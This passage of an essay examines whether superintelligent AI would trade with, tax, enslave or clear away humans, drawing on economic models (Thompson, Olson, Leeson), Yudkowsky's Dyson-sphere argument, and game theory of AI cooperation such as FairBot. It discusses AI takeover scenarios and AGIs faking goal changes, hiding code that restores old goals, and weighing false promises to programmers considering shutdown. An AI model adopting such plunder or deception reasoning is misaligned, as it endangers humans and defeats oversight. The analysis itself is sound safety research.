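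*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives reasons to think people will fare better than horses did. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI may not be a perfect substitute for people. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AI systems, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make. These points are reasonable for an economy in which property is secure. But the last assumes that the owners stay in control, and an AI strong enough to take people's land could presumably take their shares too.

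### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful things for people. They could clean the insides of pipes, drive away other insects, look for leaks inside walls, or leave a kitchen when asked, and people can't get most of these services by force. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation for the lack of trade, that ants have nothing to offer or nothing people couldn't simply take, is mostly wrong.

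Ants might also be cheap to employ. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if supplied as sugar, and she guesses that $5 would lure them away from foraging. A colony that size can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, so it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, a job for which a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

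In her view, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for even five minutes. An AI could talk to humans, so the communication problem would not apply. She adds that trade needs very little shared understanding, since being able to tell an ant "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be useful.

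That sentence is also a threat, and the ants would gain from the deal only because people could otherwise kill them. Even if ants could talk, trade with them could still fail for other reasons:

- **Upkeep.** A million ants can live on $3 of sugar, but people need farmland, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI might want the land for something else, or find it inconvenient to keep the air breathable.
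- **Trust.** The ants might take the honey and come back next week. If even one in a hundred resented the deal enough to chew through the wiring, people might prefer not to have them around. The cost of supervision can make help worth less than nothing. A comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.
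- **Replacement.** Perfectly honest ants would still lose the cafeteria job to a machine that cleaned the floor for $4.

Grace accepts that humans may eventually have less to offer AI than ants have to offer us. But she points out that AI may become powerful well before it can do everything people do, in which case people would still be useful for some niche tasks for a while.

Being able to communicate also doesn't give an animal bargaining power. A sheepdog understands its owner's commands and does valuable work, but the owner decides what it gets in return.

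### Punishment and flight

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) tries to show that even a case that looks hostile need not end in ruin. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans, that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and humans own the zinc. He then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

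At first humans can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If they would lose 8 from a theft but only 3 from recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that humans might sensibly tolerate some theft, just as societies put up with some crime. An AI could therefore steal 2 at a time unpunished, unless people are willing to punish a small theft at a loss to deter the next one.

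In Thompson's next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. Thompson bases this case on the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of how towns compete for residents who can move. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. So the AI may prefer to *skim*, taking little enough that people keep their production where it is. It never pays for zinc, because it gets more by skimming than it would by trading.

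People gain from moving only if a rival AI would take less from them, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. They also have to be able to take their means of production with them. A chemist can take her skills to another territory, but a farmer has to leave his land behind. Thompson also recognises that the AIs might collude, which would leave people with nowhere better to go.

### A bandit who stays

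When people can't leave, the ruler's interest in what they produce may still protect them. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking a share every year, because people who expect to lose the whole harvest have no reason to plant one. Olson called this stake in other people's output an *encompassing interest*.

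In 1996, Martin McGuire and Olson worked out how much such an interest restrains a ruler. Suppose, for example, that people would produce 100 if untaxed, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. A 50% tax then raises 25, half of the 50 they still produce. A tax of 40% or 60% raises only 24, so a selfish ruler stops at 50%. He will also build a road that costs him 1 if it raises output by more than 2, since he collects half the increase.

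The ruler gains from what people produce, so self-interest gives him little reason to protect those who produce nothing. The retired mechanic would only be an expense to him, unless neglecting the mechanic made other people work less.

Thompson applies this reasoning to a single AI that rules everyone. Let *S* be what the AI gets by plundering everything this year, *T* the tax it could collect every year instead, and *s* the smaller amount it could take each year after a plunder, when people have little reason to produce. (These letters have nothing to do with the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.) If δ is the AI's discount factor, taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

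*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and therefore

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

This is the same formula as the threshold for honesty in the monthly swaps, with plunder as the temptation. If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the threshold is 80/95, or about 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and plundering 145, so the AI taxes. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and plundering 120, so it plunders. The formula also determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, but *s* is then low because people have left.

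Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital mind can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future, because a short-sighted system that became powerful would have more reason to plunder. Some researchers have proposed such designs in the hope that these systems would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off.

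But living for a long time doesn't guarantee a high discount factor. If the AI sees a one in five chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, its discount factor is at most 0.8. The same is true if it can invest what it steals and make it grow by 25% a year, because 100 today is then as good as 125 next year. With these numbers, an immortal and perfectly secure AI would still plunder if it could make its resources grow by more than about 19% a year. That is a problem for the argument, because many people expect a superintelligence to grow its resources fast.

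Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by capping its taxes, because people would then produce more. Human rulers have sometimes done this. But nobody could hold this AI to the cap, so people would have reason to trust the cap only while they thought the AI gained by keeping it, which is the commitment problem again.

### Payment in advance

The weak can also protect themselves by having little worth stealing. The economist Peter Leeson described this in "Trading with Bandits" (2007), a study of west central Africa in the late precolonial period. Armed traders from nearer the coast could overpower inland producers of goods such as ivory, rubber and wax. The producers responded by keeping hardly any stock. Traders who wanted goods had to pay in advance, which gave them a reason to keep the producers who owed them goods alive and working.

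Thompson uses Leeson's idea for an AI that has only one chance to take anything from humans, and so has no interest in their future output. The game has these steps:

1. Humans decide whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves.
2. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, the AI can take what little there is, ignore the humans, or pay them in advance.
3. If it has paid, humans make the zinc and hand it over.

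Humans expect the AI to steal any surplus, so they don't produce one. Suppose the AI could pay them in advance for zinc, which would be worth 10 to it after subtracting the payment. Ignoring humans is worth 6, because the AI can then use its time elsewhere. The zinc comes later, so the AI multiplies the 10 by a discount factor. It pays in advance if that factor is at least 0.6, and otherwise it leaves humans alone.

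Thompson's payoffs suggest that this case is less bleak for humans than the ruling AI, though he presents it as the bleakest. Humans get their best result if the AI pays, and they are better off ignored than robbed. Under the ruling AI, the best they can hope for is a tax. The cases differ because humans here can choose how much to produce, whereas they have no choices under the ruling AI. A population that could credibly refuse to work would have some leverage over a ruler too.

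Refusing to work helps people only if the AI can't force them to work. The game also ends as soon as people deliver the zinc, so the AI has no chance to take its payment back. A real AI might, but people could guard against that by asking for something they can use up straight away, such as food or medical treatment. Forced work is harder to prevent, because an AI strong enough to take everything people have could probably threaten them with something worse than poverty.

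### Survival as livestock or slaves

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But some of the outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are still very bad, such as one in which a ruling AI taxes people as heavily as suits it and gives them nothing in return.

He also considers whether the AI might enslave humanity, and concludes that his reasoning would still apply. A patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education whenever they raised output enough, and would avoid torture to the extent that it lowered output. He calls this a shield against "gratuitous cruelty". It would not protect people from cruelty that raises output, which slave-owners have often found useful, or protect those too old or ill to work.

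One of the works Thompson argues against is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who warned in 2023 that humans could end up permanently disempowered. Humans who were taxed or enslaved forever by a superintelligence would clearly be disempowered. So Thompson's model, if it is right, is an argument against extinction and total confiscation, but much less of one against permanent disempowerment.

Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, and that greater harm would give them more reason to pay. But an AI that needs nothing from people is hard to pay, however much they want to, and if they did have something it wanted, the AI might take it instead of bargaining.

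### What if the strong can do without the weak?

In the example with a tax of 20, the AI gets only 5 a year after plundering because it still depends on the people it has robbed. It could instead remove them and use their land and energy itself. If this yields *r* a year, *r* replaces *s* and the condition becomes δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *r*), as long as *r* is below *T*. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 20, the threshold rises quickly as *r* increases.

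| Yearly yield without the weak (*r*) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing is at least as good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | none |

Once the AI can get more from the land and energy than it could collect in tax, no amount of patience protects the weak, because plundering gets it more in the first year and every year after. At a yield of 25 and a discount factor of 0.9, plundering is worth 325 and taxing is worth 200. At a discount factor of 0.99, plundering is worth 2,575 and taxing is worth 2,000, so a more patient AI gains more by getting rid of people.

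Patience can even lead an AI to destroy people. Suppose people have nothing worth plundering, and clearing them away and rebuilding would set the AI back 500 in the first year, after which the land would yield 25 a year. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9, which cares mostly about the near future, would lose 275 overall from this plan, while taxing people is worth 200, so it would spare them. With a discount factor of 0.995, the AI gives weight to returns centuries away. The plan is then worth 4,475 and taxing 4,000, so it would clear people away.

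Thompson argues that even if an AI could make zinc better than people can, it might have more valuable uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering. It would then gain by leaving zinc to humans. This argument from comparative advantage, like Salib and Goldstein's similar one about an AI short of chips, works only while processing power is scarce and people live on things the AI doesn't want. It also fails once the AI can design a simple machine that makes zinc with less land and energy than people use, because the machine would need very little of the AI's processing power.

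The outcome depends on how *r* compares with *T* as technology improves. Better technology could raise both, since people with better tools would produce more for the AI to tax. But the AI could use the same discoveries to build replacements for people that it wouldn't have to feed, so *r* would probably overtake *T* eventually, though nobody knows how long that would take. Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened when Europeans reached the Americas. Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land they lived on.

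### Places an agent doesn't care about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares studied a more general version of this question in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" (2016). In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent can act in each and move resources between them. The agent cares about what happens in some regions and is indifferent to the rest. They show that it will generally take resources even from the regions it is indifferent to, because this is its best plan whenever it can get more resources out of a region than it uses up in extracting them and has a use for them elsewhere.

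Suppose an agent cares only about its paperclip factory, and a village lies in the next valley. Clearing the valley would use 3 units of energy and yield 10, a net gain of 7 for the factory. The agent has no reason to give up those 7 units for the villagers, even though it has nothing against them. The villagers would be safe if they could make clearing the valley use more than 10 units, or if they produced more than 7 units for the factory while they lived there.

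*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) cites this work in connection with the hypothesis that most advanced AI agents would have an incentive to acquire resources. This is still a hypothesis about real systems because the proof concerns an agent that always finds the best plan for a fixed goal. Future AI systems may not be like that, and they may care at least a little about the village.

### Would a superintelligence spare some sunlight?

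A common reply is that a superintelligence would have no need for Earth because the solar system is enormous. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Its builder would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the builder would lose that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77.

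Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to. If he handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible things than that to spend it on. Similarly, a builder with no interest in Earth would still count a small loss as a loss.

People could instead try to buy the sunlight by offering something worth more than $77. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would refuse if it could get the same thing more cheaply, just as Arnault won't pay $77 for a biscuit that he can buy for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use $77 worth of sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence wants than it could make with the same sunlight. In the terms used above, he expects *r* to be greater than *T* even for this tiny share of the Sun's output.

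The argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting ever more energy. An easygoing one might be content with a few solar panels. Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to count on every superintelligence being easygoing. If a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider the AI a failure and build another. And a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get things done was to build helpers that weren't lazy. The first reason is weaker if governments restrict what companies can build.

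A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need roughly 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive, but one that didn't care would need some other reason to give up the energy.

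## Would powerful agents cooperate with one another, and would they be friends?

Superintelligences could have a lot to offer one another, even though humans may have little to offer them. In his December 2025 talk, Millidge considered a future in which many AI systems compete and none dominates. He was responding to a worry, which he traces to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", that AIs might copy themselves until there are barely enough resources for them all. Any AI that used resources for friendship or art would then lose out to those that used everything for survival and copying.

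Millidge replies that living things have always competed this hard. Plankton species share much the same water and sunlight, yet no species has displaced all the others. When one species becomes common, its rivals gain more by evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and Millidge compares it to people banding together against whoever is winning.

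Millidge admits that plankton presumably have no values, so although they are evidence that competition leaves room for variety, they don't show that it leaves room for kindness. His evidence for kindness is humans, who also evolved under harsh competition. A group that cooperates can beat people who fight alone. In his account, affection keeps allies together when one is in trouble, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy helps to stop anyone becoming too powerful for the rest to control. Societies then developed ideas such as justice and charity, which spread because they helped large groups to cooperate. Millidge thinks a society of AIs might arrive at something similar. One commenter on the talk doubts that the resemblance would be close, since evolution could have produced tool-users whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

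### Six conditions

Millidge thinks such values evolve only under certain conditions, and he isn't sure that AI agents would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Would AI agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | Perhaps not, if the gaps grow until one agent is a singleton |
| Gains from joint action | Agents with wholly opposed goals have nothing to trade | Less often, if each agent pursues a single goal for a very long time |
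| Cheating is possible but others can deter it | Many human values exist to prevent cheating | Perhaps not, if agents can read each other's minds |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat suffers for it later | Probably better than humans do |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | Probably better than humans do |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow general rules because they can't work out every case | Perhaps not, if they can calculate when to cheat |

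He adds that game theory assumes separate agents, whereas AIs might merge.

These are conditions for human-like values, but cooperation needs fewer of them. If AIs could read each other's minds perfectly, cheating would disappear and loyalty would lose much of its use. Millidge calls this a "hyper-cooperative" world and thinks losing some human values might be an acceptable result.

### Why cooperation might be easier for AI

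An AI that doesn't age has no obvious last round in which it could cheat without facing retaliation. It may also never forget how others behaved, whereas people often escape the consequences of what they did decades ago. Under Nowak's rule for reputation, if people know how one stranger in four has behaved, helping can spread only if the recipient gains more than four times what the helper gives up. If AIs shared their records and knew how 95% of the agents they met had behaved, the recipient would only have to gain about 5% more than the helper gave up.

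AIs could also pass their internal states to each other directly instead of putting everything into words. Millidge thinks this could remove a limit on size that human empires faced. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might decide to take the throne himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

Copies don't always want the same thing, though. Two copies of an AI that wants more paperclips have no reason to quarrel, but if the AI wants to be pharaoh, its copies are rivals because only one of them can be. Copies can also diverge, especially if they are light-years from each other. Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for parts of a large mind that start reproducing for their own benefit.

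### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once. Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to play a single round of the postal swap, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither Ann nor Bob would gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest example of cooperation is a program that sends its goods only to an exact copy of itself. Two copies trade honestly, and neither owner can do better by switching to another program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one of them makes them cheat each other. A program might instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. That fails when both programs try it, because the first runs the second,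 which runs the first again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, since each one's move depends on the other's. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

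1. Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If *P* had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
3. Anyone can see this from FairBot's code, so there is a proof of the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
4. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, whenever that kind of statement has a proof, *P* has one too.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof of *P* and cooperates.

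The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Two programs that defected only if they could prove that the other would defect would also find their proof, by the same five steps, and both would defect.

FairBot cooperates only with a program that will cooperate back, so nobody can exploit it as long as its logic never proves anything false. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that two FairBots are in equilibrium, because Bob can get at most 3 by submitting something else. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

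Barasz and colleagues think FairBot cooperates too readily, because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With the usual payoffs, the programs score as follows.

| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
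|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, partly by cheating the one opponent that never retaliates.

Two FairBots that search only through proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, so they don't need unlimited computing power. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the result as a proof of concept, and modern AI systems are very different from these programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, about which nobody can prove much. An agent would also need a way to check that the code it has read is the code its partner is running.

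### Would agents want others to read them?

An agent may prefer to stay hard to read. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that has to defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if they can't tell which it is.

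Suppose the AGI loses 100 if the attackers destroy the castle and 10 if they raid the fields. If it can lie, and everyone knows this, the attackers learn nothing from what it says, so they raid the fields and it loses 10. If it can't lie, it loses 50 on average. Staying silent doesn't help, because the attackers know that an AGI with a strong castle would say so, and they will treat silence as a sign of weakness.

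Self-Aware Systems (2009), in the summary of a talk on cooperation, predicts that entities in conflict will make their structure so complex that competitors have to waste resources on it. So agents may be open with partners and hide from enemies, and an agent that expects its partner to become an enemy has a reason to hide from its partner too.

### Merging

Two agents could also stop being rivals by combining their goals. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggests that an AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paperclips. The resulting mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples.

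Suppose the two AIs have 1,000 units of metal between them, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. A war would destroy 100 units, and the paperclip AI has a 99% chance of winning the rest. It can therefore expect 891 paperclips from fighting, and the staple AI can expect 9 staples. If they instead build a successor that makes 990 paperclips and 10 staples, both do better.

The two AIs would have to write their successor's goal carefully. If it maximised 0.99 times the number of paperclips plus 0.01 times the number of staples, it would never make a staple, because each unit of metal would add 0.99 to the total as a paperclip and only 0.01 as a staple. The staple AI would get nothing and would rather fight. It could insist on a fixed division of the metal, or on a lottery that gave it all the metal one time in a hundred. The two could also agree that each extra paperclip or staple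 would count for less than the one before. If the successor maximised 0.99 times the logarithm of the number of paperclips plus 0.01 times the logarithm of the number of staples, it would use 99% of the metal for paperclips and 1% for staples.

Millidge mentions work by Andrew Critch on combining goals by giving each a weight, like a share in a company. He argues that a mind formed this way is unlikely to want only paperclips, because agents that don't care about paperclips would refuse to join. But the staple AI gets its 1% only because it could have fought, so an agent that could neither fight nor withhold anything would have no basis for demanding a share.

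Miller and colleagues describe how a merger can go wrong later. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agree to value both products equally. They later meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 40 of each product, while giving in would produce 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each item is worth half a point, war is worth 40 points and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. The paperclip AI now hates the only thing it originally wanted, although it agreed to both changes. It could have protected itself during the merger by also adopting a rule against any further change that its original goal would count as a loss.

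### Why rational agents may still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that intelligence may not be enough to prevent war, although some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents never to fight one. Building on Fearon's work, they describe three ways rational agents can end up in a conflict when another outcome would have been better for all of them. They add that some agents may want conflict.

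Private information can lead to a fight that both sides would rather have avoided. Suppose Ann and Bob both claim a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is weak. If he is, he would win only 20% of the time, so he will accept almost nothing. If he is strong, he would win 70% of the time and won't accept less than 50. Offering him 50 would leave Ann with 50 for certain. Offering almost nothing is worth about 82 to her on average, so she takes the risk. If Bob turns out to be strong, they fight, and Ann gets 10 on average and Bob 50. Both would have preferred a settlement that gave her 45 and him 55.

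Bob can't avoid this by telling her that he is strong, because he would say the same if he were weak. He may also be unwilling to prove it, for instance if his strength comes from a secret weapon that she could learn to counter. AIs might solve this problem by each making a copy of itself. The copies could inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to know to reach a bargain.

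Rivals may fight because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. A declining power, for example, may attack because its rival can't bind itself to be generous later. Two countries that want a holy site they can't divide have the same problem. They could toss a coin for it instead of fighting, but the loser would have as much reason to fight as before. AIs might solve this by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement.

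**Miscoordination.** Ann and Bob may each commit to a demand before knowing what the other has committed to. Suppose they are dividing 100, and each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will settle for 40. If a clash leaves them with nothing, demanding 60 is worth 42 on average, while settling for 40 is worth 40. So both demand 60, and they fight. Being better at keeping commitments doesn't help, because it makes backing down harder.

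Powerful agents could agree beforehand on a second procedure to follow if their demands clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses a more developed version of this idea, from a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The result depends on assumptions that the agenda aims to relax.

Spiteful agents, which value harm to others, are more willing to fight. If Ann gains half a point of satisfaction for every point Bob loses, a war that takes 20 from each of them feels to her like a loss of only 10, so she will turn down settlements she would otherwise have accepted. AI systems could become spiteful if developers train them to do better than their opponents, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming the others.

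The remedies may also come too late. Clifton and colleagues point out that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or design a trustworthy successor. An AGI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind a rival that didn't. Partial progress could make things worse, because agents may make more threats if their threats are more credible.

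Powerful agents of similar strength would therefore have better ways of keeping the peace than human governments do, and strong reasons to use them. War between them would still be possible, particularly early on.

### Would it be friendship?

Two FairBots cooperate without caring about each other, so they aren't friends. Companies also make agreements and protect their reputations, and one commenter on Millidge's talk says he wouldn't care about a world that contained nothing else.

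Another commenter thinks Millidge fails to separate caring about friendship for itself, which humans evolved to do, from habits of cooperation that agents learn because cooperating benefits them. The commenter considers the caring robust but the habits fragile, and thinks an agent doesn't need great intelligence to drop a habit. For example, a child who always asks her parents for lifts stops soon after she has a better way to travel, and someone who has walked the same way for decades learns a new walk as soon as she puts on high heels.

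On this view, an agent that cooperates out of habit will betray its partner almost as readily as one that cooperates out of calculation, though it may take a little longer to notice that betrayal has become the better option. The commenter concludes that neither agent is a real friend.

How quickly an agent drops a habit probably depends on how easily it can tell that the habit is no longer useful. A woman in high heels notices the problem at her first step, but someone considering betraying an old partner can't test the choice first, and the damage may not appear for years. An agent that knows its forecasts are poor therefore has a reason to keep a rule against betrayal even when breaking it looks advantageous. Better forecasters have less reason to keep the rule, so the commenter's objection is strongest for the most capable agents.

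The objection also assumes that the agent cooperates as a means to some other goal and is free to stop. An AI might come out of training valuing its partners' good for its own sake, in which case the objection gives no reason to expect betrayal. But something has to produce that kind of caring, and the usefulness of cooperation doesn't do so by itself. Another comment in the discussion concedes that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but says it doesn't do so reliably.

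### Changing one's goals to be trusted

Miller and colleagues describe how usefulness could produce it after all. They argue that an AGI may gain by changing its *utility function*, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them.

Suppose Alice can do an AGI a favour worth 10 to it, but will do so only if she expects to get something the AGI values at 2 in return. Once she has done the favour, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her. She expects this, so she refuses, and the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI changes itself so that breaking its word would feel worse than losing 2, and shows her the change, she does the favour and it rewards her, which leaves it 8 better off by its old goals.

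The AGI couldn't get the same result by behaving well while keeping its goals, because Alice responds to what she thinks it will want later. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a paperclip AGI whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

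If the change lasts, it solves the commitment problem, because the AGI keeps its new goal after it grows strong. This also answers the commenter, because the AGI had an instrumental reason to start caring about its programmers and now cares about them for their own sake. For a similar reason, evolution in the envelope game favors people who don't calculate.

For this to happen, three things have to be true:

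- The AGI expects the change to serve its old goals.
- It needs to worry about how others treat it.
- Others can see its goals, at least in part.

An AGI that quickly became stronger than everyone else would fail the second condition and would have no reason to change. The third is hard to meet because the AGI would benefit more from faking the change, since its partners would trust it and it could still betray them. It might hide a program that later restored its old goals. Partners would look for evidence that was hard to fake, and a reformed AGI would even have to search itself for traps left by its earlier self.

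Reputation is also a weaker safeguard against cheating when agents can change their own goals. A human who cheats may need years to rebuild trust, but an AGI that broke its word could visibly rewrite its goals and be a credible partner the next day, so it has less to lose by cheating.

Not every change that agents made to themselves would be friendly. An AGI that has to divide $100 with someone could make itself hate receiving less than $80, and the other side might then give way. If both did this, neither would get anything. An AGI could also make itself more willing to carry out blackmail threats. Agents could use the same ability to commit to each other's welfare or to the incompatible demands that Clifton and colleagues worry about.

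Fierce competition could push the friendly changes to an extreme. Miller and colleagues imagine AGIs that can barely survive and that win partners by giving more weight to being a good ally. Each has to outdo the others, so each gradually gives up what it originally wanted until it cares about almost nothing except being a good ally. They could stop this only by agreeing on a limit and keeping to it. Alexander feared that competition would strip away values such as loyalty, but in this scenario it would preserve the traits that win allies.

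As in the envelope game, an agent gains by truly caring about its partners only if they can tell that it does. But if they can predict everything it does and punish any betrayal, they don't need to know its motives, and two FairBots can cooperate without caring about each other. Friendship between powerful agents is most likely to be worth having when each can judge fairly well what the other wants but can't be sure of catching every betrayal. Human friends are roughly in this position, and AI agents might pass through it quickly if they became much better at monitoring each other.

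## Could others give the strong a reason to spare the weak?

When a wolf seized an infant gelada, the adults drove the wolf off. The infant had nothing to offer the wolf and couldn't hurt it, but was still partly protected because others would retaliate on its behalf. Adult geladas may be defending relatives. Protectors who aren't relatives need some other reason to intervene.

### Joining forces against a bully

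In nomadic bands of hunter-gatherers, adult men treat each other roughly as equals, and even the strongest man or the best hunter can't order the others about. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that such groups stay equal on purpose, because the followers dominate their leaders. He thought humans were as inclined to dominate each other as chimpanzees and gorillas are, and that a band stays equal only while its members keep watch for anyone who starts to bully.

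The members of a group have selfish reasons to restrain a bully. Boehm (2000) points out in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* that a man who robs or beats one person may do the same to others, so people try to stop him before he gets to them. Bands that hunted large animals also needed to share the meat evenly, since any hunter could have a run of bad luck, and a bully who took the biggest share would have ruined the arrangement. The group can criticise an offender, shun him, expel him or, as a last resort, kill him.

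In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm says that spears and language help make this possible for humans. Spears let a weak man kill a strong one from a distance, and language lets people report what a bully did when nobody else was there. He adds that the band has to be close to unanimous, because a bully with allies could start a fight that did more damage than the bullying. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* argues that weapons were probably less important, since groups of wolves or chimpanzees can kill their own kind without them at little risk to themselves, and that the ability to plan an attack in words mattered more.

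None of this requires anyone to value equality. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* simulates individuals who want only to dominate others and avoid being dominated. They can still form an equal society if the parameter representing gossip is high enough. An experiment with the Hadza of Tanzania, who are known for sharing, suggests something similar about real people. According to *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026), a press release, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, Kris Smith and colleagues let 117 Hadza adults privately redistribute food between themselves and an unnamed campmate. Many were content with an unequal division that favoured them. Much of the sharing in a Hadza camp may therefore depend on what the neighbours would say.

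Boehm's account of how this began is harder to test. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes the primatologist Richard Wrangham, who relies on the same idea, as saying that nobody can work out how often early humans executed their bullies.

The protection also has gaps. The equality Boehm describes is between adult men, and he sets aside domination within families, which he says exists in egalitarian societies too. A group that can restrain the strong can also turn on the weak. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* notes that an alliance able to kill the most intimidating man in the band could kill anyone else, including someone blamed for bad luck. Hierarchy returned when people settled in larger groups, partly because a capable leader was useful to them.

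Coalitions become harder to hold together as the strong agent grows stronger. In the earlier playground example, the strongest child has a strength of 10 and the other five have 4 each, so any three of them can stop her. If her strength grows to 17, stopping her takes all five, and she can protect herself by bribing one. At 21 she is a singleton, stronger than all five together, and doesn't need to bribe anyone. The others must therefore act while they are still stronger together than she is. They also need to believe that she might later do to them what she does to the weakest child.

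### What bystanders learn

Bystanders can also punish a bully by refusing to deal with him. They might refuse because they take his treatment of the weak as evidence of how he would treat a partner. In an experiment described earlier, people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third party if the helper had believed that nobody would have a chance to repay the help.

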